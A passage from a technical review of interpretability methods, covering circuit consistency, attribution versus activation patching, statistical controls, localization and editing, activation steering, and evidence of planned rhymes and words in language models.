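Sun avoids a cutoff by treating the scores of all roughly 79,000 edges as a "soft circuit" and comparing the full rankings. Two addition subtasks count as equivalent in Gemma-2 2B if their rankings have a correlation of at least 0.6, which gives the five families described earlier. The number of families also depends on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one family, and about 80 percent of the families emerge between 0.58 and 0.79.

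The families correlate with the model's performance. The model is more accurate when the longer number comes first, and in some cases reversing the order changes accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun sees this as a sign that the model hasn't learned that order doesn't matter in addition. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. Rank correlation also gives equal weight to every edge, so noise among thousands of unimportant ones can make two similar mechanisms look different.

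The spectral method from Zhang and colleagues ranks parts of the model by the gradient directions that paraphrases share. To make the ranking more consistent, they wrote 100 examples for each task, with five paraphrases each, and averaged the gradients within each set of five. A head's score also depends on how closely its layer's attention gradients align across examples. All of the method's top ten heads for the Mary and John task belong to the known 26-head circuit, though EAP-IG did equally well. Agreement with one well-studied circuit doesn't show that new paraphrases would produce the same ranking.

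### Whether the circuit belongs to the task

Even a stable circuit may contain components that the model uses for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this with the recurring nodes described earlier. They defined a task's circuit as the nodes that ranked highly for at least half of its prompts. They then zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts from every task. The table shows how much more accuracy a task lost when they zeroed its own circuit than when they zeroed another task's.

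| Scoring method | Heads and MLPs | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs recur from prompt to prompt, but removing the circuit for science questions damages addition about as much as removing the addition circuit does. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur between prompts. In Gemma-2 2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, so they did not produce circuits that were both task-specific and consistent across prompts.

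The overlap comes largely from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them whole MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker. Relevance patching gave somewhat more specific circuits of heads and MLPs. But in this setting, the scoring method affected the circuit more than the task did. Circuits from relevance patching and EAP-IG for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had an index of 0.56 with each other.

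The result suggests that locating a disposition in whole layers can be misleading, because an MLP that matters for choosing between rewards may matter just as much for arithmetic. However, zeroing a whole MLP is a drastic intervention, and a matched pair of prompts that differ only in the delay could reveal a specific effect that this test misses.

Zhang and colleagues also compared heads across 12 tasks. Nine early heads helped on all of them, while two late heads raised the logit difference by 0.32 and 0.40 on two versions of a number-comparison task. They describe those two heads as having no notable effect on the other tasks, but their table shows a significant drop of 0.50 on the Mary and John task, so heads that help with one task can still interfere with another.

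### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data would not help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group as the variance study, tested for this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In that network, 85 circuits reproduced the answers perfectly, and each had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

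The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions.

The count somewhat overstates the disagreement because it includes every working circuit, not only minimal ones, so some may differ only by connections that do nothing. But more than one circuit remained even when the smallest were preferred. Language models may have less room for alternatives than these networks because they learn far more tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that, in real models, alternative neuron circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. It may therefore be hardest to claim a unique circuit when the choice between two rewards is close.

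Circuits can also share a core while differing in their other parts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models encode concepts such as toxicity and sentiment across 100 prompts, and found that the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones. Reporting how often each part recurs is more informative than presenting a single circuit.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be enough that it predicts and controls behaviour. That standard is reasonable for steering a model, but not for disabling a disposition that has a backup route.

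### Controls to look for

A reader can judge a claimed circuit by asking for these checks:

- Random subgraphs of equal size, with the same mix of heads and MLPs. Removing any large set of parts damages a model, and removing MLPs tends to do more damage than removing heads. Li and Subramani matched both size and type, and found that removing the circuit for Boolean logic did little more harm than removing random parts.
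- An unrelated task that uses the same answer format. If a circuit for patience matters equally for choosing the larger of two numbers, it probably isn't specific to time.
- Resampled prompts, with the whole search repeated each time. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples. Researchers should also test the final circuit on prompts they didn't use to find it, because some parts rank highly by luck.
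- Confidence intervals over prompt pairs. If recovery averages 0.30 over 100 pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.40. Reversed and relabelled versions of a pair are not independent, so they should stay together in the resampling.
- A correction for many comparisons. If a researcher tests 1,152 heads at the usual 5 percent level and none matters, about 58 will still look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a cutoff of 0.000043. Reaching that cutoff by comparison with random shuffles takes at least 23,000 shuffles. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, is less strict and usually suits a shortlist better.

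The number of comparisons includes every layer, position, metric and cutoff the researcher tried, even those left out of the paper. Zhang and colleagues' cross-task table has 144 entries, so by chance six or seven would pass its loosest threshold of two standard deviations. One entry for their random control set passed that threshold.

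## Combining attribution, patching and other evidence

Gradient scores, exact patches and probes each produce a list of important parts, but these lists are not independent evidence. Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching, and researchers usually run every method on the same model with similar prompts. How much evidence an extra method adds depends on how its test differs from the earlier ones.

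### From screening to confirmation

Suppose a researcher wants to find the heads in Qwen3-4B that carry a preference for later rewards. The first prompt design is the labelled choice between two sums of money. The second asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Should Ana turn down 100 dollars in 2 weeks to get 300 dollars in 2 years?", and half of its questions are worded so that "yes" means taking the sooner reward. Before running anything, the researcher sets aside some pairs from the first design and decides on the smallest effect that matters, say a recovery or disruption of 0.05. The search then has five steps:

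1. Score all 1,152 heads on the first design with a gradient method, for both denoising and noising.
2. Patch the 100 heads with the largest absolute scores, in both directions.
3. Patch a random sample of the other 1,052 heads to estimate how many important ones the screen missed.
4. Choose a set of heads using the exact effects, and patch the whole set together on the reserved pairs.
5. Patch the same set on the second design without choosing again, alongside random sets of heads from the same layers.

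In step 3, the researcher looks for the false negatives that patching a shortlist can't reveal. Suppose they sample 50 of the 200 heads ranked 101 to 300, and 100 of the 852 heads ranked below those. If three of the 50 have effects above 0.05, then probably about 12 of the 200 do. If none of the 100 does, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that at most 3 percent of the 852, or about 25 heads, have effects that large.

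Sampling in bands also helps the researcher decide what to do next. If the missed heads lie just below the cutoff, the shortlist was too short. If they are spread evenly through the rest of the ranking, the gradient scores are not much use for ranking these heads, and the researcher should correct the scores or patch everything.

The top-scoring parts can't replace this sample, because the errors in their scores often differ from the errors in the other parts' scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on the Mary and John task in Gemma-2-9B, using the top-scoring parts' errors to correct the other scores nearly doubled the average error.

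At ten runs per second, patching 250 heads in both directions on 100 pairs takes 1.4 hours, and patching all the heads takes 6.4 hours, so a researcher could reasonably skip the screen. The screen is much more useful when each head at each position is a separate node.

### What agreement between attribution and patching shows

We can write a head's patching effect on the first design as $T + D$, where $T$ is the head's contribution to the disposition and $D$ is everything specific to those prompts, such as reading a dollar amount or printing a label. The gradient score is $T + D + E$, where $E$ is the approximation error. Patching on the second design gives $T + D'$, where $D'$ is everything specific to the second set of prompts.

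Comparing the two methods on the same prompts tests whether $E$ is small, but it can't separate $T$ from $D$, because both methods measure their sum. The table shows the correlations across heads in three invented cases. In the first, $T$ and $D$ vary equally and are independent. In the other two, no head contributes to the disposition. In all three, the variance of $E$ is a fifth of the variance of $D$.

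| What the heads do | Attribution against patching, same prompts | Patching against patching, new design |
|---|---|---|
| Half disposition, half prompt-specific | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| All prompt-specific | 0.91 | 0 |
| No disposition, but half of $D$ comes from an answer format that both designs share | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The same-prompt correlation is above 0.9 whether or not the disposition is present. The new design distinguishes the first case from the second but not from the third. To distinguish the first from the third, the second design needs a different answer format as well as different wording.

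Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran EAP-IG and activation patching on the same prompts, which stated rewards and delays explicitly. Both methods highlighted attention in layers 21 to 24 and the MLPs in layers 31 and 35, and the paper treats this as validation that both recover the same circuit. The agreement is good evidence that the gradient scores were accurate enough to rank layers. But each pair contrasted a prompt containing a deadline with one that had none, so a part that only detects deadlines would score highly with both methods. When the researchers patched pairs in which neither prompt had a deadline, the MLP effects were much weaker. There were only ten such pairs, but the result suggests that the agreement was partly due to the deadline.

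It helps to run both attribution and patching on each of two prompt designs, changing one thing at a time, so that a disagreement can be traced to the method or to the prompts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used attribution both on these prompts and on simpler ones without time words, but they didn't patch the simpler ones. Their other patching experiment, on classifying goals, changed the task, the prompt structure and the length together. That experiment highlighted MLPs in layers 8 to 11 that the other methods had not, and they say they can't tell which change was responsible.

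Some errors would go undetected in all of these comparisons. Every experiment used the same model, and the patching experiments all scored a short answer at the end of a prompt. The model has to bring any such answer to the last token in its later layers, so a part that does this would appear in every list. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between the choice task and the classification task may reflect only a "common decision readout". They could also read an unrelated quantity, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, from layers 19 to 31 with about 95 percent accuracy, so these layers hold more than time preference.

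### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two lists drawn at random from the same layers will share some entries. If the lists have $k_1$ and $k_2$ entries and there are $N$ layers, the average number in common is

$$\frac{k_1 k_2}{N}$$

Two top-five lists chosen at random from the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B would share an average of 25/36, or 0.69, layers. But the two methods may both favour later layers for reasons unrelated to time. If both lists come only from layers 17 to 35, there are 19 candidates and the average rises to 25/19, or 1.32.

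| Candidate layers | Average number shared | At least one shared | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.69 | 55% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 19 | 1.32 | 83% | 40% | 8.4% |

Three shared layers would be significant at the usual 5 percent level under the first assumption but not the second. Looser matching makes chance agreement even more likely. If two methods' top layers count as matching when they are at most one layer apart, they match by chance 8 percent of the time with 36 candidates and 15 percent with 19.

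In the classification task, Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured how much each layer added to recovery at the last token, first with the short-term prompt as clean and then with the long-term prompt as clean. The top five layers were 21, 22, 24, 25 and 27 both times. This is very unlikely to be chance, since two random sets of five layers would match completely only once in 11,628 draws, even if there were only 19 candidate layers. But the two experiments used the same 160 pairs with the roles swapped, so the match mainly shows that the measurement is repeatable.

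The unrelated task recommended earlier as a control for circuits is also a better baseline here than random lists. Attribution on the time task should overlap more with patching on the time task than with patching on the unrelated task.

### Comparing results at one node size

A layer can look important or unimportant depending on whether the researcher scores its heads separately or together. Suppose three heads in one layer score +1.0, +0.9 and −1.7, and its other heads score zero. All three could appear in a list of top heads, but the layer's total is only 0.2. Another layer might have 32 heads that each score 0.1. None would appear in the list, though the layer's total is 3.2.

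Rios-Sialer and colleagues counted top-scoring heads and MLP neurons when they used attribution on the simpler prompts, but they patched whole attention and MLP outputs. These are different quantities, so a mismatch needn't mean that either method failed. Researchers can add the signed gradient scores within each layer before comparing them with layer patches. They can't similarly divide a layer's patching effect among its heads, so they need to patch the heads separately.

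Attribution and patching also have to cover the same token positions to be comparable. In the classification task, patching layer 18's attention at only the last token had very little effect, but patching it at all 34 positions had one of the largest effects of any attention layer. An attribution score summed over the whole prompt should be compared with the all-position result.

### When the methods disagree

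Once the prompts, metric, positions and node size match, the remaining disagreements can be informative.

| Disagreement | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High gradient score, no patching effect | The response flattens or turns back before the full change; later parts offset a large change but not a small one; EAP-IG credits the part for interactions with others | Patch a third, two thirds and all of the change |
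| Patching effect, gradient score near zero | Saturated attention; direct and indirect effects that cancel in the gradient | Keep the exact result and correct the scores of similar parts |
| Opposite signs | The slope reverses along the way; the methods use different sign conventions or start from different runs | Test the convention on a part with a known role, then patch part of the change |
| Readable by a probe, no patching effect | The model doesn't use the information for this answer; a backup supplies it; the model uses it at another position | Patch other positions, and patch suspected backups together |

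Partial patches show how the metric changes as an activation moves toward its patched value. Suppose the metric is $y = a - a^2/2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 3. The gradient at the start is 1, so attribution predicts a change of +3. Patching a third of the way changes the metric by +0.5, two thirds by 0, and the full patch by −1.5. The gradient has the right sign for a small change but the wrong sign for the full patch. The Hessian-based reliability score in *When Attribution Patching Lies* can flag parts of the model where this happens before anyone patches them.

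### What probes add

Information can be readable in a model's activations long before the model acts on it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues plotted Qwen3-4B's activations just after the marker that opens the model's turn, and the eventual choices were already separable at layer 0, where the model has done almost no computation. This is probably because the stated deadline largely determines the choice, so even an early trace of the deadline is enough to predict the answer.

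A probe is more useful after patching has shown that a part matters, because it can help identify what information the part carries. The researcher can train the probe on prompts where the later reward is A and test it on prompts where the later reward is B. The probe should still work if it detects "later", but should be wrong nearly every time if it detects the label.

High probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where an intervention will work, and several studies have found mismatches between where a property can be located and where it can be controlled.

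### Does location predict where to edit?

If a fact is stored in a particular layer, that layer would seem the natural place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLPs around each layer. They then edited one layer at a time with ROME, a method that replaces a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

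$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and the two together explained 94.8 percent.

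A ceiling effect partly explains that result. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so little variation remained for any measure of location to predict. The follow-up experiments are more convincing. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Layer choice explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

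Tracing was most informative when the editing goal copied the tracing setup by adding noise to the subject and training the model to produce the right answer anyway. Even then it added only about 3 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that editing one layer can override what others contribute. They conclude that tracing finds where a representation carries information, which isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. By the same reasoning, a high patching score at layer 24 would be evidence about how the model makes the choice, but would not by itself show that layer 24 is the best place to change the model's patience.

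Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing. It had drawn attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average there than at other tokens.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a reason why some localization methods guide edits badly. It distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from the later parts that extract it and raise the answer's logit. Causal tracing and attribution patching selected a larger share of the extraction parts' weights, which the paper argues makes edits less robust. If so, localization could still guide editing by targeting the lookup parts. A study of patience could make the same mistake by selecting an MLP that raises the logit of the later option's label. Disabling that MLP might change which label the model picks without changing the preference it expresses when it answers in a full sentence.

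### Does successful control reveal location?

The opposite inference, from a successful edit to the location of a behaviour, also has problems. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) began with a known result about truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to select 16 heads and added a "truthful" direction to each one's output. This made the model's answers to trick questions more truthful and worked much better than the same procedure at 16 random heads. Truthfulness therefore seemed to be represented in the heads they had selected.

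Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple direction with an edit trained to favour truthful answers. This worked about as well at the 16 chosen heads as training across all the heads, and it was often just as good at random heads. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Each of five was enough on its own, although none had high probe accuracy. If those 24 are representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work (95 percent interval roughly 70 to 430), and it would make little sense to say that truthfulness is located in each of them.

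Each trained edit wrote its change through a single chosen head, but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so it could use information that the chosen head didn't contain. Training also allowed the edit to add new behaviour, whereas an ordinary patch inserts an activation that the model computed itself. The experiment is a strong argument against inferring location from an optimised edit, but a much weaker one against inferring it from patching with matched prompts.

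Anyone who uses an edit to support a claim about location should therefore also tune equally strong edits at random locations for comparison. The comparison with random heads in the original setup was misleading because the simple direction came from the same activations as the probes, so heads with poor probe accuracy were likely to get poor directions.

Similarly, steering can work at many layers, so its success at one of them does little to locate a preference. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* learned directions from questions about short and long time horizons, then used them to shift the model's choices between sums of money. For a ten-year delay, the model required a delayed reward more than 56 times as large when steered towards impatience as when steered towards patience. A random direction at right angles to the learned one had smaller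 and less consistent effects, so the learned direction clearly mattered. However, the effect appeared across a broad range of layers, with no unique best one.

### Tracing how steering changes refusal

Cheng and colleagues traced how a steering vector for refusal produces its effect after it enters Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They treated the steered run as clean and the unsteered run as corrupted, with the same prompt in both, and scored edges with EAP-IG. Between 8 and 11 percent of the edges from the steering layer onwards recovered 85 percent of the effect on the logits, while the remaining edges recovered almost nothing.

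Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors from three training methods in the two smaller models. The vectors pointed in rather different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42), but any two of their circuits shared about 90 percent or more of the smaller one's edges. Random circuits of this size would share roughly a tenth. High overlap doesn't guarantee that circuits have the same function, so they also ran each vector through the circuits found for the others. Most of the steering effect remained, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 percent of it.

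Chance can't explain this agreement, but the shared setup may be part of the reason for it. The study added all three vectors at the same layer and didn't test other layers. The contrast also traces the effect of an added vector, and the model may refuse harmful requests by another route without steering. Finding that route would take a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

The circuits did lead to a useful prediction about control. Very few of the strongest edges led into attention queries or keys, which determine where heads attend. When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83 percent of its effectiveness on average. Freezing the value vectors, which determine what the heads copy, reduced its effectiveness by 64 percent. The circuits were useful for predicting control here because the researchers had located the effect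 of the same intervention they later tested.

They also used the attribution scores to simplify the vectors, setting 85 to 96 percent of the coordinates to zero while keeping most of the effect. In Gemma, however, zeroing the smallest coordinates worked almost as well up to about 80 percent, so attribution helped mainly above that level.

### Where to train after locating a change

Fine-tuning offers another way to test whether knowing where a behaviour is located helps to control it. Asiaee compared Pythia-410M with versions fine-tuned on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA). For MMLU and PubMedQA, copying the activations of five parts from the fine-tuned model recovered more than 90 percent of the improvement in answer likelihood. If those parts carry the improvement, training near them might reproduce it efficiently.

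Asiaee tested this with adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model's weights. The adapters in each comparison had the same number of trainable parameters and differed only in location. The table gives the average loss on test questions, where lower is better.

| Location of the adapter | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
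| Random blocks | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| All blocks | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

Patching beat random placement on MMLU and PubMedQA by less than the variation between training runs. On GSM8K, it did worse than both alternatives.

Asiaee's theory separates two requirements. If the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two models' outputs, some local adapter satisfies

$$R_{\text{adapter}} \le R_{\text{fine-tuned}} + L\,(\delta_{\text{patch}} + \varepsilon)$$

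where $R$ is the expected loss. The term $\delta_{\text{patch}}$ is the distance between the patched model's outputs and the fine-tuned model's, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the adapter's outputs and the patched model's. Good localization can make the first distance small. It does nothing to guarantee that an adapter in the same place can learn to produce the activations that patching simply copies in.

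The recovery figures for the five parts are also less impressive than they look, because the likelihood score included the token that ends the answer. That token accounted for 89 percent of the improvement on MMLU and about 60 percent on PubMedQA, so much of the change found in these parts may be learning to stop after a short answer. On GSM8K, where the token accounted for only 6 percent, the top five parts recovered 34 percent of the improvement.

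The adapter experiment was also an imperfect test of location, because Asiaee chose the adapter blocks using only the scores of attention heads. Whole MLPs held three to five of the top five places in the exact single-part scores, so adapters placed according to the full ranking might do better.

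## Where models hold a planned word

Rhyming couplets are useful for studying latent planning because the first line constrains a word the model won't write for several tokens. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the second line should end in a word like "night". In the couplets that *Where's the Plan?* examined, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. Researchers can score the rhyme automatically with a pronouncing dictionary, and changing "fright" to "fear" gives them a matched prompt that needs a different rhyme.

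A model can also rhyme without planning. It could write most of the second line without representing its last word, then attend to "fright" and pick a rhyme that fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) calls this improvisation. Evidence of planning has to show that an early representation of the rhyme word causes the model to end the line with that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to that ending (backward planning).

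### Readable is not the same as used

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treated successful probes of a prompt as evidence that a model plans its response. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of the paper's experiments, in which a model continues a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted which of four common animals the model would name, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer.

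They then replaced that token's activations, at every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the story switched to the other animal less than 10 percent of the time, so the last token was not the main source of the choice of animal, however well the probe worked. The model may have represented the animal at earlier tokens, which the patch did not change and the model could still read.

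Early work on multi-step tasks has the same limitation. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving stacked blocks into a target arrangement. When models planned successfully, their middle and upper layers contained readable information about a few upcoming moves. This does not show that the models used that information to choose their current move.

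### Attribution graphs and a rhyme in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, provided the first causal evidence of planned rhymes. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, with attribution graphs. Such a graph shows which learned features contributed to one another, and to the output, on a single prompt. Building one takes four steps:

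1. Replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features. Add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output on this prompt stays the same.
2. Freeze the attention weights and the normalisation scales at their values in the original run.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove weak contributions and group features with related meanings.

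With one transcoder per layer, the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$w_{s \to t} = a_s\, d_s^\top g_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $t$'s input at the place where $s$ writes. If $a_s = 4$ and $d_s^\top g_t = 0.3$, then $s$ contributes 1.2. Unlike an attribution patching score, this number is exact for the frozen model, because freezing makes every route between features linear. Lindsey and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with 30 million features that can each write to several layers.

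Because the graph freezes attention, it leaves out a feature's effect on where heads attend. Suppose a feature's only role is to raise a head's attention weight on the rhyme word from 0.1 to 0.9. The graph shows what the head copies from that word, but not that the feature directed the head there. Lindsey and colleagues encountered this problem in a circuit for French antonyms, where a crucial interaction seemed to work by changing where heads attend. The omission also matters for couplets, because only attention can carry a rhyme from one line to the next.

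In the best-known example, the prompt was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" ran through the newline token between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise rather than plan ahead.

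They tested this by intervening in the original model. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" changed the final word only at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time. The rest of the line changed too. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The original "rabbit" features also promoted features that precede comparisons, which helps explain the word "like".

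This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning in the examples shown, but it doesn't show how common planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their transcoder missed some features or because the model didn't always plan. More generally, their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

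### The same poem in a smaller model, and some code

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a feature as planning if it passes two tests. First, the direction it writes must promote a token that appears later in the output. Second, subtracting that direction must remove the later token and change both the next token and at least one token in between.

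No feature passed both tests at any point in the line. In the circuit for "habit", features for speech sounds combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, which suggests the model improvised the word. But this was one poem, and the researchers required their circuits to recover only 60 percent of the model's original prediction, so the circuits could have missed a planning feature.

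On 60 programming problems that the model could solve, the same method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unclassified. In one planning case, the model was about to write a comma inside a sorting command, which would let it add an instruction to sort by the second element (index 1 in Python). Suppressing features for "1" made the model close the bracket instead.

This example shows a weakness in the second test. Once the bracket closes, there is no place left for the sorting instruction and its "1", so the later changes follow automatically from the first. The feature might represent the number, or just that another argument is coming. Suppressing other features equally strongly would show how often an ordinary disruption passes the test.

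A more persuasive case comes from the base model, without instruction tuning, which failed to write the correct formula for tetrahedral numbers. It had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign in a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it, though the planning problems may have been harder.

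### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen began with a shorter distance, from an article to its noun. They tested the models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, which they had Claude 4 Sonnet generate and then checked by hand. Of these, 105 called for "an". Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Larger models did better on the "an" cases, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent right.

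In that model, attribution graphs showed features for words such as "accountant" activating features that promote "an". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely. When models had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features didn't help. The interventions had little effect for nouns that take "a", probably because "a" is the default.

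A noun feature might also promote "an" directly, just because the two often occur together. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much smaller, so most of the influence ran through intermediate features.

The model may still treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. "Is 1" is much less plausible as a single unit. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but failed to use it when choosing the verb. Models with at least 8 billion parameters chose the right verb every time.

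*What's the plan?*, a separate study despite its similar title, added a control to this kind of task. It steered Gemma 3 27B towards the answer "1" on questions whose answer was 3. On one question about lost keys, the steered model wrote "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never answered "1", so steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb. On average, however, steering changed only 9 percent of answers from 3 to 1.

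The ability also seems specific to each task. When Hanna and Ameisen tested models on the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they found few planning features, and no model got more than about 60 percent of the "la" cases right.

### Does the second line prepare for its rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen found that models writing couplets mostly retrieved the rhyme late. Their largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that detect line endings caused it to attend back to the first line and copy the sound of the rhyme.

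Their graphs held attention fixed, so they tested this step separately. They redirected the five attention heads most affected by those features from the end of the first line to the start of the text, which substantially reduced rhyming. When they activated the features too soon, most models rhymed more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

They next replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme. With this steering, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which counts as forward planning under their definition. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second lines written with and without steering, then asked the model to finish both versions while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so although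 steering had changed the wording of the line in the larger models, the new wording didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

*What's the plan?* used a different test and reached a more positive conclusion. It removed the first line and asked the model to complete the second line alone, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". All 23 models it tested, including Qwen3 models, produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering similarly favoured the rhyme the model had been steered towards.

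The two findings are compatible. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering already pushed the model towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small additional effect of the wording. Removing the first line makes the test more sensitive, but also makes it easier for shared subject matter to affect the result. A line about stars makes "night" more likely whether or not the model planned that word. Steering partly controls for this, because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. But a vector built from lines ending in "-ight" may also carry some of their subject matter.

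Hanna and Ameisen found some features in the larger models that prepare short phrases, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". When they activated such features in ordinary stories, the largest model wrote coherent text that contained the intended word, and adapted the preceding words to fit it, in about 10 percent of its outputs.

### The rhyme word or the newline

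*What's the plan?* also tested where in the prompt a model can be steered. For each of ten rhyme families, it averaged the activations at one token across 85 first lines. The steering vector was the scaled difference between two families:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{target}} - \bar{x}_{\text{source}})$$

Adding this vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding it at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

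*Where's the Plan?* compared the same two positions with probes and patching, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. It trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line, then tested them on 200 more. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, probes at the newline did much better, and in the larger models they clearly beat probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. It was also clear in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

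Patching gave different results. The researchers patched one token at a time from a run with a different rhyme word and counted how many completions used the new rhyme. They tested five prompt pairs, with 20 completions each. The table shows the results for some of the models when the researchers patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
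| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the newline. Patching one layer at a time showed that the information moved there around layer 30, where the effect of patching the rhyme word fell sharply and the effect of patching the newline rose. The newline effect peaked at layer 33, where 63 percent of completions took the new rhyme (95 percent interval 48 to 78 percent). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent, so five pairs are enough to establish the shift but not its exact size. Steering vectors built from 1,000 prompts confirmed the shift.

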